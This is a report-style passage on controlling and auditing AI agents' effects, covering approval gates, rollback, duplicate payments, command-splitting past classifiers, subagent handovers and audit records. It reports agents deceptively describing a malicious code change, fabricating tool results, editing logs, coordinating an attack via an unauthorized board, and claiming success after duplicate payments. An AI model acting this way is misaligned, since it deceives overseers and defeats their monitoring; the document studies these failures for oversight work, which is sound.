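| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since no tool could have revealed some of the changes, but agents also missed many that their ordinary reading tools would have shown. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, while a status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

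A notice can also arrive too late, so the service has to check the approval. In a coding experiment, three of the models fixed bugs and tried to publish the fixes after someone had revoked permission to publish to the live system. Without a check, all 12 publications went through, and the code passed its tests. When the service checked the approval, it blocked all 12 attempts. An agent can continue working after a refusal if it has another authorized option. In 11 of the 12 blocked runs, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

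The check is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the data. The bank cannot lock the company's approval system while it makes a payment. The proposed solution is a *reservation*, a short-lived permit for one exact effect. The approval service issues the reservation, and the other service uses it up in the same step as the write. If the manager revokes the approval after the reservation is issued, the payment can still happen until the reservation expires. A short expiry limits this risk but makes slow requests more likely to fail.

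Strict version checks can also interfere with the agent's own work. In one test, each model sent two changes to a ticket together, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer applied. If the person meant to approve both changes, a designer would do better to present them as one combined effect.

### Acting first and undoing later

Checking everything beforehand takes work, and some effects are hard to predict. A company could instead let the agent act and reverse whatever turns out badly. Databases have long done this with *transactions*, which apply a group of changes together or not at all. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes Cordon, a system that extends the idea to agents. It holds outgoing effects in an outbox until it has checked the whole group. The invoice assistant's emails could wait there until all the payments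 had gone through. But the payments could not wait until the end of the run, because the assistant needs the bank's completion dates to write the emails.

After an effect has occurred, a system can use a *compensating action*, a new operation that reverses or makes up for it. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem on *sagas*, which are long transactions divided into smaller ones. If one of the smaller transactions fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier ones in reverse order.

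*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines compensating actions with saved copies of the agent's workspace. Planarian runs the agent's local tools in a sandbox and sends the agent's requests to outside services through a proxy. A *statepoint* records the files and running programs in the sandbox and the agent's position in the list of outside requests. Planarian waits for unfinished calls to finish before it saves a statepoint, so the sandbox state and the position in the list are from the same moment.

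Suppose the assistant marks three invoices as paid in a remote database and writes a local report. For the database change, Planarian's proxy does three things in a single transaction:

1. It saves the three rows as they were, marked "open".
2. It runs the assistant's change.
3. It records which rows the change affected.

If the manager rolls back to the earlier statepoint, Planarian writes the saved values back to the database and then restores the sandbox. Restoring only the sandbox would remove the report but leave the invoices marked as paid. Planarian leaves the agent's conversation intact and adds a description of the restored state, so that the agent has a record of what it tried and does not repeat the mistake.

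State management added 1% to 3% to completion time in tests of system and database administration. Those tests replayed recorded tool calls, so they measure the time added by supporting undo, not how often undoing repairs a real mistake. The prototype can compensate only for database commands, and it assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. That assumption is often false for a company's ledger. Planarian also rejects, before execution, any outside request that it cannot compensate for. The company therefore still has to know in advance whether an effect can be undone.

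### What cannot be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the right to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. They sort actions into five classes, which the office assistant's work can illustrate:

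| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | List the invoices on the company's own system |
| R1 | Restoring the saved state | Edit a private draft |
| R2 | A known further step at a limited cost | Make a booking that the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who can open the ledger |
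| R4 | No recovery is possible | Email the cleaning firm's earnings to the caterer |

A payment doesn't always belong in the same place in this table. The company might be able to recall it for a fee, might need the supplier to agree, or might find that a fraudster has already emptied the account. Researchers also classify email differently. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats a sent email as correctable, while Waghmare and Sufi count a message to outsiders as irreversible. The first view is reasonable if the email gave the caterer the wrong payment date, but not if it revealed the cleaning firm's earnings, because the caterer would still know them after a correction. When Sufi, with AI assistance, reviewed 148 of the classes in their registry of tools, only 75 of the ratings matched, so it is worth testing whether a tool labeled reversible really is.

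Restoring the earlier state can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both changes every time. A procedure that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a comparison of the two would have shown a perfect recovery.

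Rollback cannot undo what people do in response to an effect. If the assistant wrongly tells the stationer that its money is on the way, the stationer may ship another order, and correcting the ledger will not reverse the delivery. Rolling back only the agent can also cause new effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat actions that have already taken effect outside. If the assistant returns to the moment before it paid the caterer, its record contains no payment, and it may pay again. One remedy is to record released effects in a separate log that rollback does not erase. Few systems are prepared for these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of outside effects was even rarer.

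### When an error message hides a success

An agent can also repeat a payment without any rollback. Suppose the assistant tries to pay the caterer $180 and the connection times out. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the payment failed, is still in progress, or went through but does not yet appear in the records. Retrying is right in the first case but pays the caterer twice in the other two.

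Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking the bank's records before resending a payment cannot always prevent a duplicate. If the bank will complete a request after a long delay, its records look the same until then as if the request had never arrived. An agent that reliably finishes the job must eventually resend a request that never arrived. If the delay is long enough, the agent will have seen exactly the same evidence for the delayed request, so it will resend that one too, and the caterer will receive $360.

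Li tested nine models on simulated services. The six strongest, under instructions to do everything exactly once, duplicated effects at very different rates depending on what had happened to the original request:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It succeeded, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% |
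| It was still in progress | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

These models usually checked before retrying an action, but this prevented duplicates only when the records already showed what had happened. They duplicated fewer actions when a service offered no way to look up past ones. In those cases, they usually asked a human operator.

Waiting before checking helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a two-minute wait, 1% of runs produced a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, 16% did, even with a one-hour wait. An *idempotency key*, a unique key that lets the receiving service ignore repeated requests, works better. When Li made every service accept these keys, the duplicate rate across the tests fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents omitted the key from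 the first request or changed it for the second. Ordinary software could prevent both errors by attaching the key itself.

Without a key, a gate can at least block an action from being repeated while its outcome is unknown. *LEANGUARD* records each approved call before it runs and blocks single-use operations from running again until the outcome is known. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds that the check on the outcome has to cover the whole intended result, because an invoice record may exist without an amount.

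Duplicates are a particular problem for approval by tool call, because the second request has the same tool, recipient and amount as the one the manager approved. Approval for a single $180 payment excludes the second one, but the gate can enforce this only if it can determine whether the first succeeded. The agent's report is little help, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said that it had completed the task. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the extra payment is refunded.

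### Which effects a preview can show

A company can preview exactly what a change will do if it controls the records involved, the call names exact targets, and the system can check and write in one step. Ledger edits, file permission changes, and a payment's recipient and amount can all meet these conditions. The payment's completion date may remain an estimate until the bank confirms it.

Commands that run other programs are harder to preview. In tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a report from a trial run greatly improved a reviewer's decisions about such commands. But a trial run shows what a program did with the files, data and network connections available at the time, and the real run may differ. A trial run can also have effects. If the assistant has to send the suppliers' details to an outside service to find out what a call would do, it discloses them before anyone has approved the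 call.

Nobody can preview how other people will respond. The manager can approve the exact text and addresses of an email, and the system can ensure it sends nothing else. But before agreeing to send it, the manager has to judge the risk that the caterer will forward the message or the stationer will ship goods because of it.

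## Where one action ends and the next begins

A company can preview and approve an action only after someone has decided what counts as one action. Developers make part of that decision when they design a tool. The agent makes part of it when it groups commands or hands work to another agent, and policy writers make the rest when they choose which steps to treat as one action.

### One call or forty

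Suppose a manager asks the office assistant to delete the records of 40 suppliers that the company no longer uses. The number of calls depends on the tools available:

| How the assistant does it | Tool calls | Approvals, if each call needs one | Effect of a limit of ten calls an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that deletes one record | 40 | 40 | Interrupts the job after ten records |
| A tool that accepts a list of records | 1 | 1 | None |
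| A script that the assistant writes and runs | 1 | 1 | None |

All three methods delete the same 40 records, so the number of calls depends on the interface and is a poor measure of how much the agent has done. A limit on deleted records would apply equally to all three, but the gate would have to count the records before they were deleted, which is easy with a list and harder with a script.

The chance that a reviewer wrongly interrupts a task also depends on how the work is divided. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary calls, as in Anthropic's tests, and its decisions are independent, it has a 0.4% chance of interrupting the script and about a 15% chance of interrupting the 40 separate calls at least once. Per-call error rates are therefore hard to compare between agents that divide their work differently.

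### Joined commands and scripts

Coding agents do much of their work by typing commands, and they can join several on one line with symbols such as &&, which runs the next command if the previous one succeeds. Auto mode's classifier treats the whole line as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the program and any further command the program assembles.

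Claude Code lets users write rules that allow or forbid particular commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, when one line joins several commands, the software checks each command separately. The line runs without a prompt only if the rules allow every command in it, and it is blocked if they forbid any of them.

Each boundary suits its purpose. A rule permits a named command, and that permission should not extend to other commands the agent attaches to it. The classifier checks for harm, which it may detect only by reading the commands together. The rules also treat some combinations differently from their separate parts. Claude Code normally lets an agent move to another folder within the project, or run a read-only command in the version-control program git, without approval. It requires approval for the two together because git can run scripts that it finds in the new folder.

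Splitting a line can also discard the reason it was acceptable. Suppose a user approves a line that tests code and then publishes it, and chooses not to be asked again. Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. The rule for publishing could later let the agent publish code without testing it.

The rules also match the text of a command, so a rule that blocks a program may miss it when the command is written differently. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent words the command. Rules that allow too much are also common. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which are nearly as permissive, at another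 43%. Auto mode ignores both kinds, because otherwise the agent could avoid the classifier by putting any command in a script.

Judging a script by what it runs is the better principle, but it works only if the reviewer can read the script. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it cannot read a program the agent has just downloaded. By default, it blocks the agent from downloading code and running it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Programs already on the computer are harder to handle, as Wu, Chen and colleagues found when they hid harmful code in them.

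### Instructions from another agent

An agent can also start a *subagent*, a second agent that does part of the job. The first agent writes the subagent's instructions, which appear where a user's message would normally be.

Suppose the manager asked the assistant only to pay the invoices, but the assistant tells a subagent to replace the cleaning firm's bank details. A reviewer that reads only the subagent's conversation will find an explicit request for that change, apparently from the user, and no sign that the manager never asked for it. The CaMeL agents that Peters-Gill and colleagues attacked failed in a similar way.

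Anthropic therefore runs auto mode's classifier at both ends of the handover, as well as on the subagent's own calls:

| When the classifier runs | What it can see | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subagent starts | The user's messages, the first agent's calls and the proposed instructions | Refuse the handover | The subagent hasn't read or done anything yet |
| Before the subagent's calls | The first agent's instructions, in place of the user's, and the subagent's calls | Refuse the call | The work looks fully authorized |
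| Before the results go back | Everything the subagent did | Attach a warning | The actions have already happened |

The first check is the best opportunity to compare the new instructions with what the user wrote. It cannot catch planted text that the subagent reads later, so another check runs when the subagent returns its results. If that check finds a problem, Claude Code puts a warning before the results instead of discarding them. This preserves useful work but relies on the first agent to respond sensibly. Anthropic's post gives error rates for single calls but not for the handover checks, so the value of those checks is still uncertain.

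Agents may also exchange messages after the work has begun. In recent versions of Claude Code, the classifier reviews each message to another agent before delivery, so it can now stop a bad instruction in these messages as well as at a handover.

Attenuated grants limit what a helper can do, whatever instructions it receives. In a blog post on authorizing agents, McGuinness recommends preserving the origin of a request with an existing OAuth extension that records an *actor chain*. The chain names the agent making the request and the agents that acted before it, so a service can identify both the user and the agent acting for them. It shows only who passed on the work, so someone still has to judge whether the user's instruction covered it.

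### Choosing a window

Any limit on a total needs a *window*, which is the period it covers and the agents, sessions and accounts that count toward it. Claude Code's auto mode uses one session as the window for refusals. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to intervene, or ends the run if no user is available.

The payment counter in the invoice run needs a window too, and so does any limit on disclosures or deletions. Banking law offers a long-tested example. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so the law has to define one transaction. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank combines separate transactions and treats them as one if, for a person p on a business day d,

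Σ cash in > $10,000 or Σ cash out > $10,000.

Each sum covers the transactions that the bank knows were by or on behalf of the same person. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and a deposit made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day. If the bank knows that the same customer deposited $6,000 at one branch on Saturday and $5,000 at another on Monday, it counts them as $11,000 on Monday and has to report them.

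That last condition matters because a bank might hold records that no one has connected. The rule for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, goes further by treating a casino as knowing what its employees learn at work, including from examining its books and logs.

Deciding who counts as one person can be difficult. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), a question-and-answer page for bankers, covers a couple who deposit cash on the same day. The wife puts $4,000 into their joint account and the husband puts $7,000 into a business account. The deposits total $11,000, but if the business is a separate legal entity, the bank does not combine them, because they were not made by or on behalf of the same person. Banks have also asked how to treat several businesses with one owner. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses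 with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, followed an earlier ruling about someone who owned three companies and regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses.

A company faces the same question when one employee runs five agents, or when five employees share one.

### A separate rule against splitting

A fixed threshold and a fixed day make the reporting rule easy to apply, but someone who knows the rule can keep each day's cash below the limit. US law has therefore made deliberate splitting, called *structuring*, a separate offense since 1986. The statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo), applies to anyone who structures transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. It allows up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal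 activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. A regulation, *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* (eCFR), also bans structuring.

*Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners explains that the ban on structuring covers transactions in any amount, on one or more days, at one or more banks. The cash need not exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. An older manual from the IRS, the US tax agency, adds that the definition extends beyond one day and one bank only if the purpose is evasion, and that it was not meant to expand a bank's duty to report.

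Purpose is hard to establish from the transactions alone, since an honest shopkeeper could easily make the same deposits as a customer who is structuring. The examiners' manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that this customer is structuring, and may need to look into the account's history and the reason for the deposits.

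A rule based on purpose is even harder to apply to an AI agent. An agent might split a payment because it followed planted instructions, because a tool rejected the full amount, or because it was trying to avoid an approval request. The company will want to know the reason afterward, but a gate has to allow or block the payment before it goes out, usually without that information.

### Judging the pieces together

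European environmental law has a rule against splitting projects, whatever the purpose. An EU directive requires authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain large projects before approving them. The EU's Court of Justice considered the rebuilding of Madrid's M-30 ring road in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008). The city had divided the scheme into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometers of existing road. Only one sub-project was that long, although the whole scheme was far longer.

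The city said it had never intended to avoid the directive, but the court did not base its answer on intent. It held that the directive's purpose "cannot be circumvented by the splitting of projects", and that projects must not all go unassessed if they are likely to have significant effects when taken together. It left the Spanish court to decide whether the sub-projects belonged together, considering in particular how close they were, how similar they were and how they interacted.

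A later case, the CJEU's *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), concerned a power line that crossed a border, with about 7.4 kilometers in Austria and 41 in Italy. The Austrian province had decided that no environmental assessment was necessary because its own part was shorter than the 15-kilometer threshold. The court ruled that the province had to consider the whole length. An agent's work can be divided in the same way when the agent uses several services, because each authorization server can check only the calls that reach it.

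Courts have also limited how far authorities must combine projects. *When two developments constitute a single project* (Hawkins) describes an English appeal about a relief road and a housing development. The court held that a combined effect on the environment did not by itself make them one project. The authorities still had to consider the combined effects, but they could assess each project separately. This suggests that a reviewer of an agent's work can take earlier steps into account without requiring the user to approve everything again as one action.

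Reviewing the whole also has little value once the parts are in place. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria* reports a later ruling that authorities may not grant building permits for parts of a larger urban development before or during the assessment of that development. The equivalent for an agent is to hold back every part of a divided action until someone has reviewed the whole.

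### What a wider window costs

Both legal systems pair a fixed unit, which makes ordinary cases quick to decide, with a rule against dividing it. A company could do the same for its agents. Suppose any payment above $500 needs the manager's approval, and the assistant pays a $900 invoice as $450 today and $450 tomorrow. Meanwhile, a window cleaner sends a genuine $150 invoice every week. The company could add payments together in several ways:

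| Payments added together | The split $900 invoice | Four weekly $150 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | No alarm |
| Same supplier, same day | Missed | No alarm |
| Same supplier, within 30 days | Caught at $900 | False alarm at $600 |
| Same invoice, on any day | Caught at $900 | No alarm |

The 30-day window catches the split but also interrupts a legitimate routine. Totaling payments by invoice number works better here because it groups payments that belong together. But it depends on accurate invoice numbers, and it would miss a single purchase billed as two invoices. The company could enforce the invoice rule automatically and have a person review only the 30-day matches, much as a bank looks into two $9,900 deposits without assuming an offense.

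A wider window also needs more storage. To add up a month's payments, the gate needs a history that outlasts each session and includes every agent that can pay. If the agents use several services, those services also need a common identifier for the user or the task, like the one provided by the missions described earlier.

The history is a privacy risk too, because it can reveal what each employee asked an agent to do and which people or companies were involved. Financial regulators also have to weigh wider collection against its drawbacks. According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, FinCEN withdrew a controversial six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transactions. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting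 thresholds for banks and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

A company can reduce the risk by keeping only the data needed to enforce the limit. To catch the split $900 invoice, the gate needs the supplier, invoice number, amounts and dates, but not the assistant's emails or the rest of its conversation.

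## What an audit needs to record

A gate has to allow or block an action before it takes effect, usually based on a single unfinished run. An auditor can wait until payments have settled and emails have gone out, and can compare the run with hundreds of others, so the best unit for an audit may differ from the best unit for a gate. But an auditor depends on what the company recorded at the time, and needs more than one kind of record.

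### Four records of one payment

An audit of a payment has to establish what the agent requested, who permitted it, what changed and what led to it. For call 5 of the invoice run, the $180 payment to the caterer, the records might look like this:

| Record | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Call log | What did the agent request? | At 10:42:07, the invoice assistant asked the bank's payment tool to pay the caterer $180. The tool replied "accepted, payment 7731". |
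| Authorization record | Who permitted it, and on which facts? | At 10:30, the manager permitted payment of this month's approved invoices, up to $500 each and $1,000 in total. At 10:42, the gate found that permission still in force, the invoice open and $730 already spent. |
| Effect receipt | What changed? | The bank moved $180 from the company's account to the account ending in 4402. The ledger changed the caterer's invoice from open to paid. |
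| Provenance record | What led to it? | The amount came from the caterer's invoice and the account number from the supplier directory, where a bookkeeper last edited the entry in May. |

The effect receipt should come from the systems where the change happened, here the bank and the ledger, because the assistant's only evidence of the change is its tools' replies.

Even those replies can be false. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a testing system that places a gateway between the agent and its tools. For each call, the gateway records both the tool's real result and the result that reached the agent, which an attacker may have altered. An auditor needs both to tell whether an agent misread a true result or acted sensibly on a false one. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* also recommends recording which versions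 of the model and the policy were active.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. A better authorization record would name the reviewer, the decisions they had authority to make, and the conditions that should have made them step in.

### How each record fails alone

If the connection to the bank times out during call 5, the call log records the request and the error, but not whether the caterer received the money. The authorization record doesn't show whether the assistant paid the caterer once, twice or never. The effect receipt doesn't show whether the manager approved the payment. Provenance can show that the account number came from the directory, but not that the manager's permission was still in force when the payment went out.

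An auditor learns more by matching the records of permissions, calls and receipts. Two receipts for one permitted payment indicate a duplicate. A call without a receipt may have failed or still be in progress. A receipt without a matching call suggests the money moved by another route, such as a script.

The agent's own account of its work cannot replace any of these records. Agents in Li's tests usually reported success even after duplicating an effect. In a worse case, METR found that one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. VERA therefore ignores what the agent claims to have achieved and uses the tool calls and the state of the test environment to decide whether a violation occurred.

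### Changes that disappear before the end

Comparing a system's state before and after a run can miss what an agent did in between. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. While editing a document, an agent runs a script with the harmless-sounding name audit.py. Someone has tampered with the script so that it also creates an unauthorized directory, which a later cleanup step deletes. An auditor would find nothing wrong in the final files, which look normal, or in the call log, which contains the script's name but not what it did.

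The remedy is to check the rule throughout the run. If d means "the forbidden directory exists", the rule is

G ¬d,

where G means "at every recorded moment" and ¬ means "not". At the start of the run, after the script and after the cleanup, d is false, true and false. The run breaks the rule at the middle moment, while a final-state check looks only at the last.

Copying the whole file system after every call would take a lot of time and storage. Fu and colleagues' system, RAS-Eval, instead checks only the facts that its rules mention, such as whether one directory exists, but someone has to anticipate which facts will be relevant. Because RAS-Eval makes these checks at tool calls, it could also miss a directory that a script creates and deletes within a single call. SABENCH scores every write in the trace, but it has a related gap because a write inside a script does not appear there as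 a call.

A call log can also overstate the harm. If a tampered script tries to download malicious software but the computer lacks a program the script needs, the download fails. Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish between persuading an agent to attempt something, carrying out the attempt and producing the harmful result.

The same problem can arise in an office. If the assistant gives an outsider access to a folder and revokes the access ten minutes later, the folder's permissions are the same as before, but the outsider may have copied everything in it.

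### Evidence from the operating system

A program normally has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The operating system can record these requests even when they come from inside a script. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these records add to the evidence that agent software usually keeps.

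Researchers recorded 4,047 sessions in which an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in its own isolated container. Some sessions were ordinary work, and others included one of 17 kinds of attack, such as a tampered tool or a planted instruction. Ten detectors then scored the sessions using application records (the tool descriptions, the user's prompt and the transcript), operating-system records, or both.

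The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen attacked session than to a randomly chosen session without a successful attack. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On types of attack they had trained on, all ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence. On families of attack absent from their training, seven did best with both and three with operating-system records alone. XGBoost, a standard statistical method, scored 0.850 on unfamiliar attacks with both kinds of evidence and 0.750 with the better single kind.

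The averages for familiar attacks show what each kind of evidence misses:

| What the attack did | Application records | Operating-system records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied private data into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tampered with an audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Manipulated text that the agent retrieved | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Steered the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

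When an attack copied private data into a log, neither the reading nor the writing appeared in the transcript, so detecting it from application records was little better than guessing. Manipulated text showed the opposite pattern because it changed what the agent wrote but changed little about how it used the computer. The figures for audit-log tampering are less certain because only 11 attacked sessions involved it.

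These scores probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if the recorded evidence showed the attack's effect, so an attack that escaped both kinds of record could not count as a miss. They also ran each agent in a separate container, which made it easier to tell which events belonged to which session than it would be on a shared computer. The recording program ran inside the agent's container, where a capable agent might interfere with it.

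Operating-system records are also too low-level for some questions. They could show that the invoice assistant sent data to the bank, but the company would still need the bank's receipt to find out who received the money.

### Comparing matched runs

Pandey and colleagues proved that some violations become visible only when someone compares runs. To find out whether their scheduling assistant lets the hidden reason for a busy slot affect its offers, an auditor can run it repeatedly on two calendars that differ only in that reason.

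Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 20 of 100 runs when another slot contains an ordinary meeting, and in 50 of 100 when it contains a confidential interview. The gap is 30 percentage points. Overall, the assistant offered slot 11 in 35% of runs, so if the reason had no influence, the typical gap from chance alone would be about

√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The reason for the meeting is almost certainly affecting the offer. With only ten runs on each calendar, the typical chance gap would be about 21 points, and the same percentages would prove little.

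To do this after an incident, the auditor has to recreate the original conditions, so the company needs a record of the starting data, the instructions and the model version. VERA saves the commands that set up each test and repeats them exactly. It also runs a harmless version and attacked versions of each case, which isolates the effect of the attack, just as the two calendars isolate the effect of the hidden reason.

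Sometimes the model is no longer available. METR could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. An auditor can still look for similar pairs among the recorded runs, but these will usually differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weaker.

### Examining a population of agents

METR's investigation of that attack shows what an audit of many agents involves. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the agents had used without permission. The copy's 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

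Investigators could often tell from a single transcript that an agent had found the board and joined the attack. By matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them, they could also determine how many agents were involved and how they were organized. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

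Viewing the agents as a group also changes how an auditor would interpret failed runs. On the evening of July 9, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. An auditor with only one of the transcripts would have seen what looked like an ordinary crash and had little reason to look for another cause. But the board showed that agents had been volunteering for experiments that could end their own runs, and that one agent then warned the others to stop. METR did not confirm that the experiments caused these seven failures. OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

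The choice of transcripts nearly misled the investigators. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for keywords related to the break-in. METR used the message board as an independent check on how complete they were. It sampled messages and looked for the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact call that had sent them, and six more to a particular agent.

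The records had other defects that an ordinary company could avoid:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, which is far too much if the question is whether an agent acted before or after someone revoked its permission.
- At least 96 transcripts contained false tool results that the agents had deliberately produced. Those METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
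- Agents edited logs that they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts METR used, because OpenAI had recorded those by a separate mechanism.

There was so much material that METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though the same model had run about 5% of the agents involved. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The one that reviewed the supposed network diagnostics did not make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive.

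OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. METR's findings are therefore mainly about how the agents behaved that week.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

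These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of them would have begun. According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, Article 12 applies from August 2, 2028. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could.

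Article 12 does not generally specify whether an event is a call, a task or an effect. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises companies to work out what to record from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. But for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act requires logs of each use, a unit closer to a task than to a tool call. These logs must include when the use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

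*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight, which such logs can miss. This is an interpretation of the law that regulators have not adopted. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act covers agents without treating them as a separate category. However, it describes the Commission's thinking about agents as preliminary and does not name a unit of record.

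Security guidance is more detailed but leaves the same question open. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents issued jointly with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed's summary, operators should monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They should also check agents' reports against system logs from independent monitoring, and hold any request to delete audit records until a person approves it. That advice fits METR's experience with edited logs and false tool results.

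### Cost and privacy

Keeping all these records is expensive and can be intrusive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. A full record of an office assistant's work could include employees' private messages and suppliers' bank details. A company can reduce the burden by reviewing a sample, deleting records after a time, or recording only effects.

Sampling works well for violations that each appear within one run. If 1% of runs contain a violation and a reviewer always recognizes one, a random sample of 300 has a

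1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one. It works badly for cooperation between agents. If a company keeps the transcripts of a random 10% of its agents, it will have both sides of only about 1% of the exchanges between two agents (0.1 × 0.1). It is safer to record every run and review a sample. METR's bill was for analyzing records, not storing them, and an auditor can return to an unread transcript but not to one that nobody kept.

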